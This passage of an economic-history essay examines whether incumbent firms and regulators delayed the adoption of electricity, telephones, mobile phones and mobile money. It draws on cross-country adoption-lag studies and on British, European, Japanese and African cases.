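A much wider sample brings in the poor countries, at the price of dropping politics altogether. Fink and colleagues estimated adoption lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, but it varies enormously from one technology to another:

| Technology | Dated from | Mean lag (years) | Countries with usable estimates |
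|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 | 71 of 73 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

The solar figure depends heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues count from 1954, when Bell Labs made its silicon cell and solar electricity was far too expensive for general use. With a lag of 56 years, the average arrival was around 2010. Most of that lag was a wait for the technology to become cheap, a delay that electricity companies can't have caused.

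Only 57 per cent of the estimates were usable, and the telephone's average rests on about a third of the countries with data (last column). Countries without early records drop out, and they are probably not a random sample.

### Where an incumbent effect would show up

Fink and colleagues also split the variation in lags into parts. They treat each lag as a sum:

lag = country part + technology part + remainder

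The country part is the same for every technology in a country, so it includes the delay when a poor country gets everything ten years late. The technology part is the same for every country, so it includes the delay when telephones reach everyone slowly because networks are expensive. If a telephone monopoly in one country delays telephones by fifteen years while everything else there arrives on schedule, those years go into the remainder. Putting them in the country part would also add them to that country's cars and tractors, and putting them in the technology part would add them to every other country's telephones.

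Together the two parts explain 72 per cent of the variation. This is less than the sum of what they explain separately (28 and 58 per cent) because they overlap, as countries have data for different sets of technologies. Based on the totals in the paper, the remaining 28 per cent amounts to a typical deviation of about 19 years, so obstruction could still have a large effect.

The 28 per cent also includes estimation error and change over time. An estimate counts as precise if it differs significantly from zero, so a lag of 40 years can qualify with a standard error of 20 years. A country that grew rich between two inventions will adopt the first late and the second early, whatever its incumbents did. The 28 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the effect of incumbents who are strong in one industry of one country, and the true share could be far lower.

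Incumbents could also affect the other two parts. If a state gives in to every lobby, all of its lags will be years longer, and the country part doesn't separate this from the effect of poverty. If producers resist a technology everywhere, they will lengthen its lags in every country, which adds to the technology part. The breakdown doesn't settle the argument in favour of the rival explanation either, because lasting differences between countries, including income, explain at most 28 per cent of the variation, and only 14 per cent once technology effects are included.

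### Do the same countries always lead?

If income, skills and infrastructure decide, the same countries should lead in one technology after another. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, checked this with about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. For each technology and five-year period they ranked the countries, then correlated that ranking with the countries' average rank across all technologies. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order every time. The median was 0.78 and the mean 0.67. (Both are slightly too high, since each technology also counts towards the average.)

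Telephone adoption is strong evidence for the rival explanation that richer countries adopt technology faster. France took 45 years to reach the number of telephones per head that the United States had in 1910, Brazil took 65 and India took 90. That order matches their incomes, although 45 years is a long time for a country as rich as France.

Among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the median correlation falls to 0.54 and the mean to 0.45. Their order changes a good deal from one technology to the next, as the incumbent hypothesis predicts. Some of the drop would happen even if incumbents had no effect, because small, accidental differences are enough to reorder countries with similar incomes. Still, rich countries are where incumbents have the best chance of deciding who is first, and where Comin and Hobijn found an effect of institutions.

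Even worldwide, income alone doesn't explain the gaps in technology use. Comin and colleagues found that the variance of technology use across countries is on average three to five times the variance of income per head. Incumbents and missing complements are both possible causes of the wider gaps.

### Earlier arrival, thinner use

The gaps have also changed in kind. Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged over two centuries while intensity of use has diverged. Their sample has 25 technologies in 139 countries, which they divide into the "Western" countries of their reference group and the rest. Their fitted trends give these values for technologies invented at the beginning and towards the end of the period:

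| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

Fink and colleagues confirm both trends for technologies invented before 1990, though they find a slower divergence in use. For later inventions, they report that this divergence has reversed, and that developing countries now use 4G at 135 per cent of the intensity of advanced ones. They call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging.

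This evidence is weaker than it looks. The only technologies in the data invented after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, and for all three the data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they have a phone. The same calculation gives 43 per cent for mobile phones, where the data count handsets. Coverage tells us something about the telephone company that built the network, but little about what the people living there can afford to do with it.

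The shrinking lags suggest that keeping a technology out of a country entirely has become rarer, or at least shorter. If incumbents still hold technologies back, the effect should now appear mainly in how much people use them, because staffing rules, licences and taxes can limit a technology after it arrives. The divergence in use fits that explanation, but it would also appear if newer technologies needed more of the roads, credit and schooling that poor countries lack. Data on machines per head can't distinguish between the two explanations because they don't record laws and licences.

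## Did gas companies and town councils delay electricity?

Electricity took an average of 49 years to reach a country, and adoption figures can't show how much of that time was spent waiting for permission. Historians can find this out for Britain from Parliament's public debates about the rules and the companies' published accounts.

Victorian Britain had plenty of capital and engineers but electrified slowly. It had a large gas industry. Private companies owned most of the gasworks, but many towns ran their own, and every town council controlled the streets where electric cables would run.

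### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

Early in 1882, Parliament received many requests for the right to supply electricity. According to an essay in *A Plea for Liberty*, a Victorian collection of writings against socialism, the applicants included gas companies and councils with gasworks as well as electric companies, so some incumbents hoped to adopt the new technology themselves. The government put these requests aside and drafted one general law. The minister in charge, Joseph Chamberlain, had bought out Birmingham's gas companies as the town's mayor.

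Under the Act, a company could get a licence from the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, only if the local council agreed. It could instead seek an order, which Parliament had to confirm. After 21 years the council could buy the company for the second-hand value of its equipment.

The gas companies were the bill's main opponents, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. They objected to licences that let rivals start up without giving them a say, but the government refused to change this. A committee had warned in 1879 that electric light in gas companies' hands "might have a slow development". Lawyers for the councils that owned gasworks argued their case before the committee on the bill. Ministers defended the purchase clause as a way to avoid another monopoly like those in gas and water, while Lord Salisbury complained that companies would bear all the risk and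 towns would take the profits.

Different incumbents gained from different rules:

| Rule | Who gained | How |
|---|---|---|
| Council consent for a licence | Town councils, especially those selling gas | They could refuse a rival or demand a large deposit |
| Purchase after 21 years at second-hand value | Town councils | They could let a company take the risk, then buy it cheaply |
| Parliamentary hearing for an order | Private gas companies | They could oppose each scheme |
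| Supply areas that followed town boundaries | Small electricity suppliers, public and private | They kept larger suppliers out |

### The law or the crash?

By 1886 only one authorised company had begun to deliver current, according to *Repeated Regulatory Failures, Electric Utilities in the UK, 1882-1934* (van der Werf, 2003). Parliament amended the Act in August 1888, and hundreds of suppliers followed. The amendment gave companies 42 years before a council could buy them, required the price to reflect future profits, and let the Board of Trade overrule a council that refused consent.

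*The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) puts more of the blame on a stock market crash. In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in London, while Thomas Edison's American business was growing on far less. The largest, Anglo-American Brush, sold other companies local rights to its lighting system and paid the proceeds to its shareholders as a 100 per cent dividend. Share prices collapsed, and investors avoided the industry for years. Kennedy and Delargy also point out that bold suppliers could get round the Act, since councils' power rested on their control of the streets. One Liverpool company strung its cables over the rooftops from 1883, and the council paid £405,000 for the business in 1896.

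For companies selling current, though, the timing of the recovery suggests that the law had held back investment. New supply companies raised a total of £76,000 from 1884 to 1886, and £995,000 in 1887 and 1888. The increase began when investors could see that Parliament would change the Act. Investors were still distrustful after the crash. In May 1887, Anglo-American Brush offered 5,000 shares and sold only 1,354.

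Kennedy and Delargy argue that fears of compulsory purchase were misplaced. The 17 supply companies that councils bought out by 1914 earned their shareholders 11.1 per cent a year on average, and only one of the sales was compulsory. But at least twelve of the companies started after the amendment, so their returns are a poor guide to what investors could expect under the original terms.

It is less clear that councils were protecting gas. Kennedy and Delargy attribute the councils' obstruction mainly to caution with ratepayers' money. Brighton's council obtained the right to supply electricity in 1883 but neither used it nor gave it up to the private company already lighting part of the town. It built its own station only when the Board of Trade threatened to take the right away. The council had no gasworks to protect, because a private company supplied the town's gas. Comparing towns with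 and without municipal gas would be a better test than looking at one town.

### Small suppliers become incumbents

The 1888 amendment left supply areas as small as before. Companies usually applied for an area under a single council, and neighbouring suppliers chose different voltages, frequencies and kinds of current. As late as 1947, Shoreditch's council supplied about one square mile of London.

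Small supply areas did little harm while power stations were small. Then engineers learned to send alternating current over long distances with low losses, and a few large stations could serve a whole region more cheaply, which threatened small suppliers. Van der Werf notes that some councils feared depending on a distant, larger town for their power. In 1919 the government proposed district boards that could force any supplier to sell to them, but the House of Lords removed that power. Parliament finally created a national grid under an act of 1926.

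Public ownership itself probably did not delay electricity. About 70 per cent of the suppliers in van der Werf's data for 1919 were municipal, and they were typically larger and had lower running costs than the private ones. Price controls hardly mattered either, since the usual legal maximum was eight pence a unit and the median supplier charged less than one penny.

### Britain and its rivals

The historian Thomas Hughes's *Networks of power* is the best-known comparison of how cities electrified. Its chapter on London is subtitled "The Primacy of Politics", and its chapter on Berlin "The Coordination of Technology and Politics". Chicago's main supplier cut prices to reach ordinary households, Berlin's concentrated on factories and transport, and London's sold light at a high profit to hotels and the wealthy. Tulane Law School's *What's Old Is New Again* summarises his finding that Berlin,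 under an autocratic government, did better than democratic London before the First World War.

Berlin does not fit easily with the idea that city ownership of gasworks blocks electric light, because Berlin owned gasworks too. But it let one electricity company use its streets in return for a share of the revenue, so the city earned more as electricity sales grew. London's many councils had no such arrangement with a single large supplier.

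Estimates in the Evening Post's *Electric Power* (1930) put Britain well behind Germany and the United States. The last two rows of the table come from *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014), which measured the electricity factories used per worker.

| | United States | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per head, about 1930 (kWh) | 813 | over 450 | 330 |
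| Share of industry electrified, about 1930 | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Factories reach the US level of 1907 | 1907 | early 1920s | early 1920s |
| Factories reach the US level of 1920 | 1920 | mid-1930s | mid-1930s |

The two measures for factories give different results for Germany. A country can run most of its machines on electricity and still use little of it per worker, and the newspaper's percentages are rough. The per-worker figures are more carefully built, and they show France and Germany following almost the same path as Britain. Neither had Britain's Electric Lighting Acts, so the Acts can't explain why British factories trailed American ones by 13 to 15 years.

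Only a few Japanese cities had gaslight when electricity arrived. Japan was much poorer than Britain, yet its factories had as much electric motor capacity per worker in 1929 as Britain's had in 1924 and America's in 1918 (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*). Their figures imply that motors running on bought electricity made up about 60 per cent of the power capacity in Japanese factories in the 1920s, a much higher share than in the United States. Japan had few gas companies to oppose electricity, but it also had fast rivers for hydropower and fewer old steam engines to replace.

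### Cheap fuel and falling water

Ristuccia and Solomou attribute the American lead to cheap coal and oil, which made electricity cheap. In 1935 British manufacturers paid about 50 per cent more per unit than American ones. But part of that gap may come from Britain's many small power stations, in which case the law partly caused the higher price.

Britain also had cheap coal by European standards, which could slow electrification as well as help it. Gooday and Harrison Moore point out that before the national grid, coal and gas were often cheaper or more convenient in England than electricity from a small local station. The Welsbach mantle, introduced in 1892, made gas light brighter, and slot meters opened the market to poorer households. Through competition, without help from Parliament, gas companies tripled their number of customers between 1890 and 1914.

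Hydropower explains much of the difference between Britain and Norway, though gas lighting was also less common in Norway. Hansard gives output per head in 1932–33, excluding private plants, as 300 units in Britain, 940 in Norway and 1,460 in Canada. Canada and Norway more clearly have waterfalls and thinly populated mountains in common than weak gas companies. However, water power wasn't essential for a quick start. Buenos Aires and Montevideo electrified rapidly with coal, according to Tafunell's *The Electric Revolution in Latin America*.

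### Factories had to be rebuilt

The economic historian Paul David gave a reason why factories would have adopted electricity slowly even without opposition. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stay close to the engine, so owners built strong, multi-storey factories. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts gained little.

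The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change in American industry between 1880 and 1930. With separate motors, factories could be lighter and lower, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. A breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole row, and workers spent less time moving half-finished goods.

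To get these gains, an owner had to replace a building that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs 100 a year to run, an electric one costs 80, and building either costs 30 a year in interest and repayments. An owner who already has a steam factory with no debt pays 100 by keeping it and would pay 110 by switching. A newcomer would pay 130 for steam and 110 for electricity. The newcomer builds an electric factory at once, while the established firm waits until its old factory wears out, even if nobody lobbies against electricity.

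American factories used 1,300 million units of electricity in 1902 and 55,122 million in 1929. Their output per worker grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened. British, French and German factories electrified at a similar pace under different laws, which fits David's account. Ristuccia and Solomou doubt that electrification always brought such gains, because across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, growth in electricity use per worker was only weakly correlated with growth in output per worker (0.22).

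### State utilities and late electrification

Several Latin American capitals had public electric lighting within a few years of London and New York. Tafunell dates the first systems in Brazil and Chile to 1883 and the first in Bolivia to 1888. But by 1930 the region used far less electricity per person than the richest economies. Comin and colleagues calculate that in 1970, countries more than 50 years behind the United States produced too little electricity to keep one 60-watt bulb lit for each person.

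After the Second World War, governments in many poorer countries nationalised private suppliers or set up state monopolies. Few of these state companies faced an older network with owners who could object, yet their records differ widely. Vietnam's connected nearly every home within a few decades. Many African utilities had to sell power below cost, so each new rural customer added to their losses. Their monopolies often kept others from building lines. About 670 million people had no electricity in 2023, more than four-fifths of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

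### How the four predictions fare

The evidence weakly supports the prediction that countries adopt a technology faster when they have no older one to replace. Japan electrified its factories quickly for a poor country, but hydropower and young industries could explain that. Much of Latin America had little gas to displace and still fell behind.

Electricity's superiority weakened barriers in some uses. Theatres, hotels and wealthy households bought electric light in the 1880s regardless of what councils thought, because it was cleaner and safer than gas. The prediction that superiority weakens barriers fails for factories, where electricity was eventually far better but adoption still took decades. There is no sign that gas companies or councils caused that delay.

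The best-supported prediction is that adoption speeds up when incumbents lose influence. Investors put money into supply companies as Parliament prepared to weaken the councils' powers in 1888. Electricity use after the 1926 reform also fits this prediction. According to Hansard (1946), Americans used 3.7 times as much publicly supplied electricity per head as the British in the mid-1920s, but only 1.9 times as much in 1935. The Depression hit America harder, which partly explains why the gap narrowed, but British use per head also rose more than two and a half times.

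Town councils probably delayed public electricity supply in Britain by about five years and kept it fragmented and expensive for much longer. There is little evidence that gas companies did the same. Britain led in steam but followed in electricity, which fits the fourth prediction, that the order of countries changes between technologies. The reversal between London and Berlin fits it too. But France and Germany trailed the United States in factory electricity by about as much as Britain did, so British incumbents explain little of Britain's lag there.

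## Did telegraph and telephone monopolies delay telephones and mobile phones?

In much of Europe, the state owned the telegraph, the telephone's predecessor. Parliament gave Britain's Post Office a telegraph monopoly in 1869, and the Post Office spent about £10.8 million buying out the private telegraph companies. When the telephone reached Britain in 1877, the incumbent was already part of the government. It could sue under the law that protected its monopoly, so it didn't have to lobby for a barrier.

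### Was a telephone a telegraph?

The Post Office sued the telephone companies and won on 20 December 1880, according to BT's *Private and municipal telephone companies*. The court had to decide whether a telephone carries sound itself or an electric signal, and it decided on the signal. The Spectator found this answer convincing: sound would take a noticeable time to travel a long distance, but a telephone call has no noticeable delay, so a telephone must send signals by wire, as a telegraph does. One judge remarked that the law was broad enough to cover electric signalling without a wire.

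The Spectator expected the Post Office to pay inventors a fair royalty. Instead, the Post Office licensed the telephone companies and charged them 10 per cent of their gross receipts. According to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons in 1884 called this charge a tax on the public.

The royalty alone can't have held the telephone back much. A company that paid a tenth of its receipts in royalties had to charge about 11 per cent more to earn the same. In Comin and Hobijn's model, with α at 0.5, a cost of that size keeps customers on the telegraph only if the telephone is less than about 5 per cent better. For anyone who needed an answer, a call saved far more than 5 per cent of the time taken by a telegram and its reply.

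Other obstacles were probably more serious. Harold Cox, a former MP, writes in his introduction to Webb's *The Development of the Telephone in Europe* (1910) that many local authorities resisted letting the companies lay cables under their streets. The main company also knew that its business would pass to the government in 1912, so it had little reason to lay cables that would take decades to pay for themselves. Electricity suppliers had faced the same problem under the 1882 Act.

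Webb and Cox were campaigning against the takeover, so their account of a jealous Post Office needs some discounting. Cox also mentions that the Post Office counted the royalty as telegraph revenue in its published accounts until about 1908. The Post Office had let its rival operate and taxed it, much as Acemoglu and Robinson say a powerful incumbent should, so it earned more as telephones spread. This weakens the case that it wanted to suppress telephones.

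### France, Sweden and the United States

French terms were harsher. From 1879 a licence lasted only five years, and the holder had to pay 10 per cent of its profits and sell its equipment to the state on demand, according to HSE University's *How the Telephone Conquered the World. Episode Six*. In 1889 the state bought out the private company's networks for 10 million francs. After that, a town that wanted a network had to raise the money for it. From 1892 the telephone service had no separate budget, so extra investment needed parliament's approval.

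French officials built the telephone network slowly because they had little money and no competitor. They don't appear to have been protecting the telegraph, since they welcomed the telephone as a cheap way to get telegrams to places that couldn't justify a telegraph office.

Sweden led the world in telephones per head in about 1893, according to Purple Motes' *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* (2010). It had several competing suppliers: a subsidiary of the American Bell company, town and village co-operatives, the General Telephone Company of Stockholm and the state's own Telegraph Department. The state protected itself to some extent. It refused General Telephone a long-distance line to Gothenburg in 1888, according to an account held by Teylers Museum, and later confined the company to a 70-kilometre radius around central Stockholm. But the two competed hard within the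 city. At the end of 1914 Stockholm had 241 telephones per 1,000 people, against 66 in Berlin, 35 in London and 32 in Paris.

The United States had a private monopoly until Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894. In 1893 it had far fewer telephones per head than Sweden, New Zealand, Switzerland and Norway. Thousands of independent companies then entered, and by 1914 it had more than twice as many per head as any of those countries. Some of those telephones were duplicates, because more than half of Americans lived in places with two exchanges that didn't connect to each other, and a shop that wanted to reach every customer had to rent two telephones.

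The table below shows telephones per 1,000 people. The 1913 figures come from Project Runeberg's *Sweden*, a digitised statistical handbook, and the later ones from newspaper summaries: *Where the Telephone Is Popular* and *World Figures* from Papers Past, and *World's Telephones* (1929) from the Manawatu Times. Webb gives 87 for the United States in 1910, but he divided by a population of 80 million. Dividing by that year's census count of about 92 million gives about 76.

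| | Who ran telephones before 1914 | 1913 | About 1919 | Later 1920s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Competing private companies | 76 (1910) | over 120 | – |
| Sweden | Private companies and the state, in competition | 39 | about 60 | – |
| Germany | The state | 19 | – | 38 (1925) |
| Britain | Mostly one licensed company, until 1912 | 16 | 20 | 36 (1928) |
| France | The state, from 1889 | 7 | – | 21 (1928) |

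Income can't explain this order, since Britain was richer than Sweden or Germany and had fewer telephones than either. Yet Germany and Switzerland both had state monopolies and still passed Britain, with Switzerland at 23 telephones per 1,000 people in 1913. When Bell's subsidiary began building a network in Germany, the authorities stopped it because it was foreign, but the threat of competition pushed the incumbent telegraph administration to extend its own telephone service.

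### Did owning the telegraph lead to fewer telephones?

In a statistical study, *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (2005), economist Scott Wallsten finds that whether a European government controlled telephones depended mainly on its involvement in the telegraph. His earlier paper, *Ringing in the 20th Century* (2001), uses data on European countries from 1892 to 1914 and on countries around the world in 1913. After controlling for income and, where possible, for lasting differences between countries, he finds that state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones and more expensive long-distance calls than private providers. Rural service, which a state monopoly is supposed to protect, was also worse. Licences that let the state take over a firm's assets had similar effects, which fits the British company's position before 1912.

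These two results make the telephone the best historical evidence so far for the incumbent hypothesis. States that owned the telegraph usually took control of the telephone too, and people used telephones less where the state ran them as a monopoly. The results don't establish that governments held telephones back to protect the telegraph, because the figures would be the same if treasuries were reluctant to lend to their telephone services.

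Evidence from postwar France suggests that the treasury explanation matters a good deal. In 1967 a French customer waited three years on average for a telephone connection, while an American waited three days, according to Gilardin's *The Arduous Rise of the Telephone in Postwar Europe*. French use of telegrams had been falling since 1920, so by 1967 the monopoly had little reason to delay telephones to protect the telegraph. Gilardin partly blames a general lack of interest in telephones.

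### Japan under military government

Comin and Hobijn use Japan to show what happens when lobbying becomes easier. Japanese manufacturers had learned from foreign partners how to make telephone equipment, as NEC did from the American company Western Electric. As they caught up, they lobbied for limits on foreign ownership and a ban on foreign investment, and the military government that took power in 1932 restricted foreign investment. Comin and Hobijn argue that telephone technology stopped improving as a result, while telegraph equipment, which the Japanese firms had already mastered, was unaffected.

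The same government let established producers limit output in their industries. In cotton spinning, mills had to leave a larger share of their newest spindles idle than of their old ones. Two cement companies with modern machinery left the industry's cartel in order to expand, and in 1934 the government forced them to accept its limits.

Telephone and telegram use then changed as the lobbying model predicts. Telegrams per head peaked in France by 1920 and fell as people switched to the telephone, but in Japan they didn't fall during the 1930s. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per head just before the military took over. The gap then reopened and didn't close until 1960, after Japan had gradually relaxed its restrictions on foreign technology.

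Several facts weaken this case. The lobbyists made telephones and wanted to keep foreign competitors out, so they were not defending the telegraph. Some of the barriers also predate the regime. Cotton came under the control law in December 1931, and the railways ministry was already planning to take over bus and truck services in 1930. War and reconstruction could account for much of the slow growth between 1937 and the 1950s. France was also an easy country to catch up with, at 21 telephones per 1,000 people in 1928.

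### Why mobile phones spread quickly where landlines were scarce

Most developing countries nationalised their telephone companies in the 1960s. *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (Wallsten 1999) reports that in 1981 there were 0.8 telephones per 100 people in Africa, 5.5 in Latin America and 83.7 in the United States. Many people could not get a line from the state companies even though they were willing to pay far more.

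Mobile phones then spread much faster than landlines had, for two possible reasons. People had no good substitute, so almost any working telephone was worth buying. Governments also licensed private mobile operators, who could build networks without going through the state company. Only the second reason would support the incumbent hypothesis, since a lack of substitutes would speed up the spread of mobile phones no matter who sold them.

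Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, studied the spread of mobile phones in 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They fitted an S-curve to each country's subscriber numbers and measured how subscriber growth varied with income, landlines, waiting lists and new licences.

Countries with more landlines per head had more mobile phones at first, contrary to the prediction that a new technology spreads faster where it has no predecessor. The estimates show this advantage fading by about 2007. Countries with long waiting lists for landlines, where the telephone company had left many customers unserved, started with fewer mobile phones. But mobile use grew so much faster there that by 1987 longer waiting lists were associated with higher use.

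The two explanations are hard to separate completely because the state monopoly created many of those queues. The typical African telephone company was a weak incumbent because its network was small, but a strong one because it had a legal monopoly on landlines. Its small network left demand for mobile operators to meet, and they needed the government's permission to enter the market.

Governments may have agreed because mobile phones did not seem to threaten the telephone monopolies. In Ghana in 1999, one mobile operator's cheapest plan cost $25 a month, or $300 a year, when average annual income was below $400, and at that price a mobile operator took few customers from the monopoly.

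### What a new licence changes

Gruber and Verboven find that competition between mobile operators speeds up adoption, even after allowing for income, landlines and waiting lists. Their estimates imply that, a year after a rival entered, a country using the early analogue systems had about twice as many subscribers as it would have had otherwise. A country using digital systems had about 1.9 times as many if the rival joined a monopolist, and 1.3 times as many if the operators started together. The boost usually ended after the first year, except where a digital rival had joined a monopolist.

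Monopolists also gained subscribers faster in the year before a rival arrived, perhaps by cutting prices or advertising. The theory of incumbents predicts this when the threat of entry is close and definite. Because of this early growth, a simple comparison of the years before and after entry understates the licence's effect.

Countries that issued their first mobile licence late had a lasting disadvantage. Gruber and Verboven estimate that such a country would catch up with an otherwise similar country that had issued one earlier only around 2002.

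An earlier study by the same two economists, *The Diffusion of Mobile Telecommunications Services in the European Union*, found that competition mattered less to the spread of mobile phones than the switch from analogue to digital, which gave networks room for many more callers. *The licensing of mobile operators in European markets* found that later entrants had very little overall effect on competition, with the Hong Kong company Hutchison Whampoa almost the only exception. Most of the gain from competition therefore seems to come from ending a monopoly.

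Wallsten's 1999 study examines how mobile competition affected landline networks in 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. It compares each country with itself over time, controlling for income, population and trends common to all. Each mobile operator that the incumbent didn't own was associated with 0.18 more landlines per 100 people, about 4 per cent of the average of 4.45. It was also associated with 54 more payphones per million people and local calls about one cent cheaper. The landline gain is modest, but it suggests that competition from mobile phones made the state companies work harder. Across 86 developing countries between 1985 and 1999, landlines also grew faster where governments had opened digital mobile service to competition.

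Selling the state company did not have the same effect:

| Change | Landlines per 100 people |
|---|---|
| One more rival mobile operator | +0.18 |
| Privatisation without a separate regulator | −1.45 |
| Privatisation with a separate regulator | −0.2 |

Selling a telephone monopoly to private owners does not end the monopoly, and the new owners have paid for it. But Wallsten warns that poor performance may be a cause of privatization rather than a result, because governments are more likely to sell a telephone company that is performing badly. The estimate for competition may have the same problem, since a government might license more operators when its telephone market is already growing.

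Myanmar is a clearer test because its state monopoly lasted until 2014. Under the monopoly, a SIM card had cost hundreds of dollars or more. In 2014 Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar opened networks and sold SIM cards for about $1.50. Subscriptions rose from about 13 per 100 people in 2013 to more than 70 in 2015, though some people had more than one. The state company found Japanese partners and cut its prices.

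Myanmar was also emerging from decades of military rule, and cheap handsets were becoming widely available. But in 2010 Myanmar had about one mobile subscription per 100 people, while Bangladesh, which was about as poor but had several private operators, had more than 40. Handsets were no more expensive in Myanmar's region, so the monopoly is the most likely reason for most of that gap.

### State companies that built mobile networks

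Many state telephone companies introduced mobile phones themselves. Of the 118 countries with analogue systems in Gruber and Verboven's data, 88 began with a monopoly, and governments often gave the first licence automatically to the existing telephone company. Most governments saw the new service as another business for the state company and a chance to train national equipment makers.

Some of these incumbents did well. In the early 1990s the Nordic countries led the world in mobile phones per head, with Sweden first at 7.56 per 100 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wiring the World*. Their telephone administrations had agreed on a common standard, and Gruber and Verboven find that a single standard sped up the spread of analogue phones considerably. Competing firms might have chosen incompatible systems. Ethiopia's state company, which faced no rival until October 2022, had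 more than 60 million mobile customers by then, about one for every two people.

A monopoly can therefore build a mobile network, and a rich, well-run one can do so before anyone else. The Nordic companies also had good landlines and few waiting lists, so they weren't using mobile phones to make up for past failures. The poor countries that kept a monopoly usually had neither advantage. Ethiopia has a large total number of subscriptions, but many African countries with competing operators had reached one for every two people a decade earlier.

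### How much of the gap remains

Mobile phones reached the average country decades sooner after their invention than landline telephones had, but the gap in use between rich countries and others narrowed much less. Fink and colleagues estimate that average intensity of use was 28 per cent of the rich-country level for landlines and 43 per cent for mobile phones, so leapfrogging closed about a fifth of the gap.

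Even those percentages are too high for the poorer countries, because the averages include the rich countries, which score 100 per cent by construction. Leaving out the rich countries lowers the average across all technologies from 53 to 44 per cent. It would also lower the figures for mobile phones and landlines, by an amount that depends on how many rich countries each sample contains.

Mobile phone use also varies widely between countries, from about 12 per cent of the rich-country level at the bottom tenth of the range to slightly above that level at the top tenth. New licences helped to get networks built within a few years of the technology becoming available, but how much people used them also depended on call prices and incomes.

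## Why did mobile money take off in Kenya and stall elsewhere?

Once people in poor countries had mobile phones, phone companies could offer mobile money, which lets people store and send money with a basic phone and no bank account. It threatened part of the banks' business, and banks could appeal to regulators who already worked closely with them. Mobile money is a useful test of the incumbent hypothesis because several African countries with similar phones and similarly sparse bank networks wrote different rules for it, and some later changed them.

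### Turning cash into messages

A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who sends the same amount of electronic value to the customer's phone. The customer sends it by text message, and the recipient exchanges it for cash with another agent. Agents buy their stock of electronic value, called a float, in advance, and that money goes into a pooled trust account at a commercial bank. If an agent buys 10,000 shillings of float and a customer then deposits 1,000, the agent's float falls to 9,000 and the customer's balance rises by 1,000, while the trust account stays at 10,000. The account always matches the electronic value in circulation, and the phone company can't lend or spend the money.

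The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched the mobile money service M-Pesa in 2007. Customers earn no interest on their balances. According to the Gates Foundation, the interest goes to a non-profit trust. Banks still hold the money, but they lose the transfer fees and direct contact with the customer.

A mobile money service is worth little until many people use it. Shopkeepers won't tie up money in a float to become agents without customers, and customers won't join without agents nearby. *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015) studied 22 developing countries and found that services either began growing explosively quite early or never did. Strong takeoffs typically happened within 17 months. A rule that discourages the first big investment in agents can therefore do more damage than its direct cost suggests.

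### Kenya's letter of no objection

In 2006 Kenya had 1.5 bank branches per 100,000 people, and 19 per cent of adults had a bank account. Most people who sent money within the country gave it to a relative or friend to carry, and about a quarter used a bus company. More than half of adults owned a phone or could borrow one.

Vodafone, a British part-owner of Safaricom, first tried using phones for microfinance loans, with a British government grant. The trial was hard to fit into the lenders' systems, so the team switched to a service for sending money home. Njuguna Ndung'u, who became governor of the Central Bank of Kenya in March 2007, writes that Safaricom developed the service with a commercial bank (Ndung'u (2017), in *M-Pesa*), so at least one bank had a stake in it from the start.

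The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) describes how Kenya's central bank came to allow M-Pesa. Safaricom approached the bank in August 2006, and the bank's lawyers had to decide whether M-Pesa was banking, which Kenyan law defined as taking deposits and lending them out. In January 2007 they concluded that it wasn't, because customers kept control of their money, nobody lent out the pooled funds, and nobody earned interest. The central bank had no clear authority over money transfers by companies that weren't banks, and a bill that would have given it some was a low priority for Parliament. In February the central bank sent Safaricom a letter of no objection, on condition that the company guarded against fraud and money laundering and kept proper records.

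M-Pesa launched in March. The first and fifth figures in the table come from Brookings (2016), the last from *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014), and the rest from the Alliance.

| Date | M-Pesa customers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| First month, 2007 | 20,000 | – |
| June 2007 | 175,000 | 577 |
| September 2008 | 4 million | 4,230 |
| November 2009 | 8.5 million | over 12,000 |
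| Early 2010 | almost 10 million, half of all adults | – |
| March 2014 | 12.5 million active in the month, all providers | – |

### Why the banks' protest failed

Ndung'u says some bank chief executives asked him in 2007 to stop M-Pesa, saying it would cause a financial crisis, and he refused. According to Brookings' *Mobile Wars and Political Barriers to Entry*, banks then went to the acting finance minister, John Michuki, and compared M-Pesa to a pyramid scheme. In December 2008 he ordered the central bank to audit M-Pesa. The banks also had a fair complaint, because they had to meet costly regulations that Safaricom didn't and weren't allowed to use agents.

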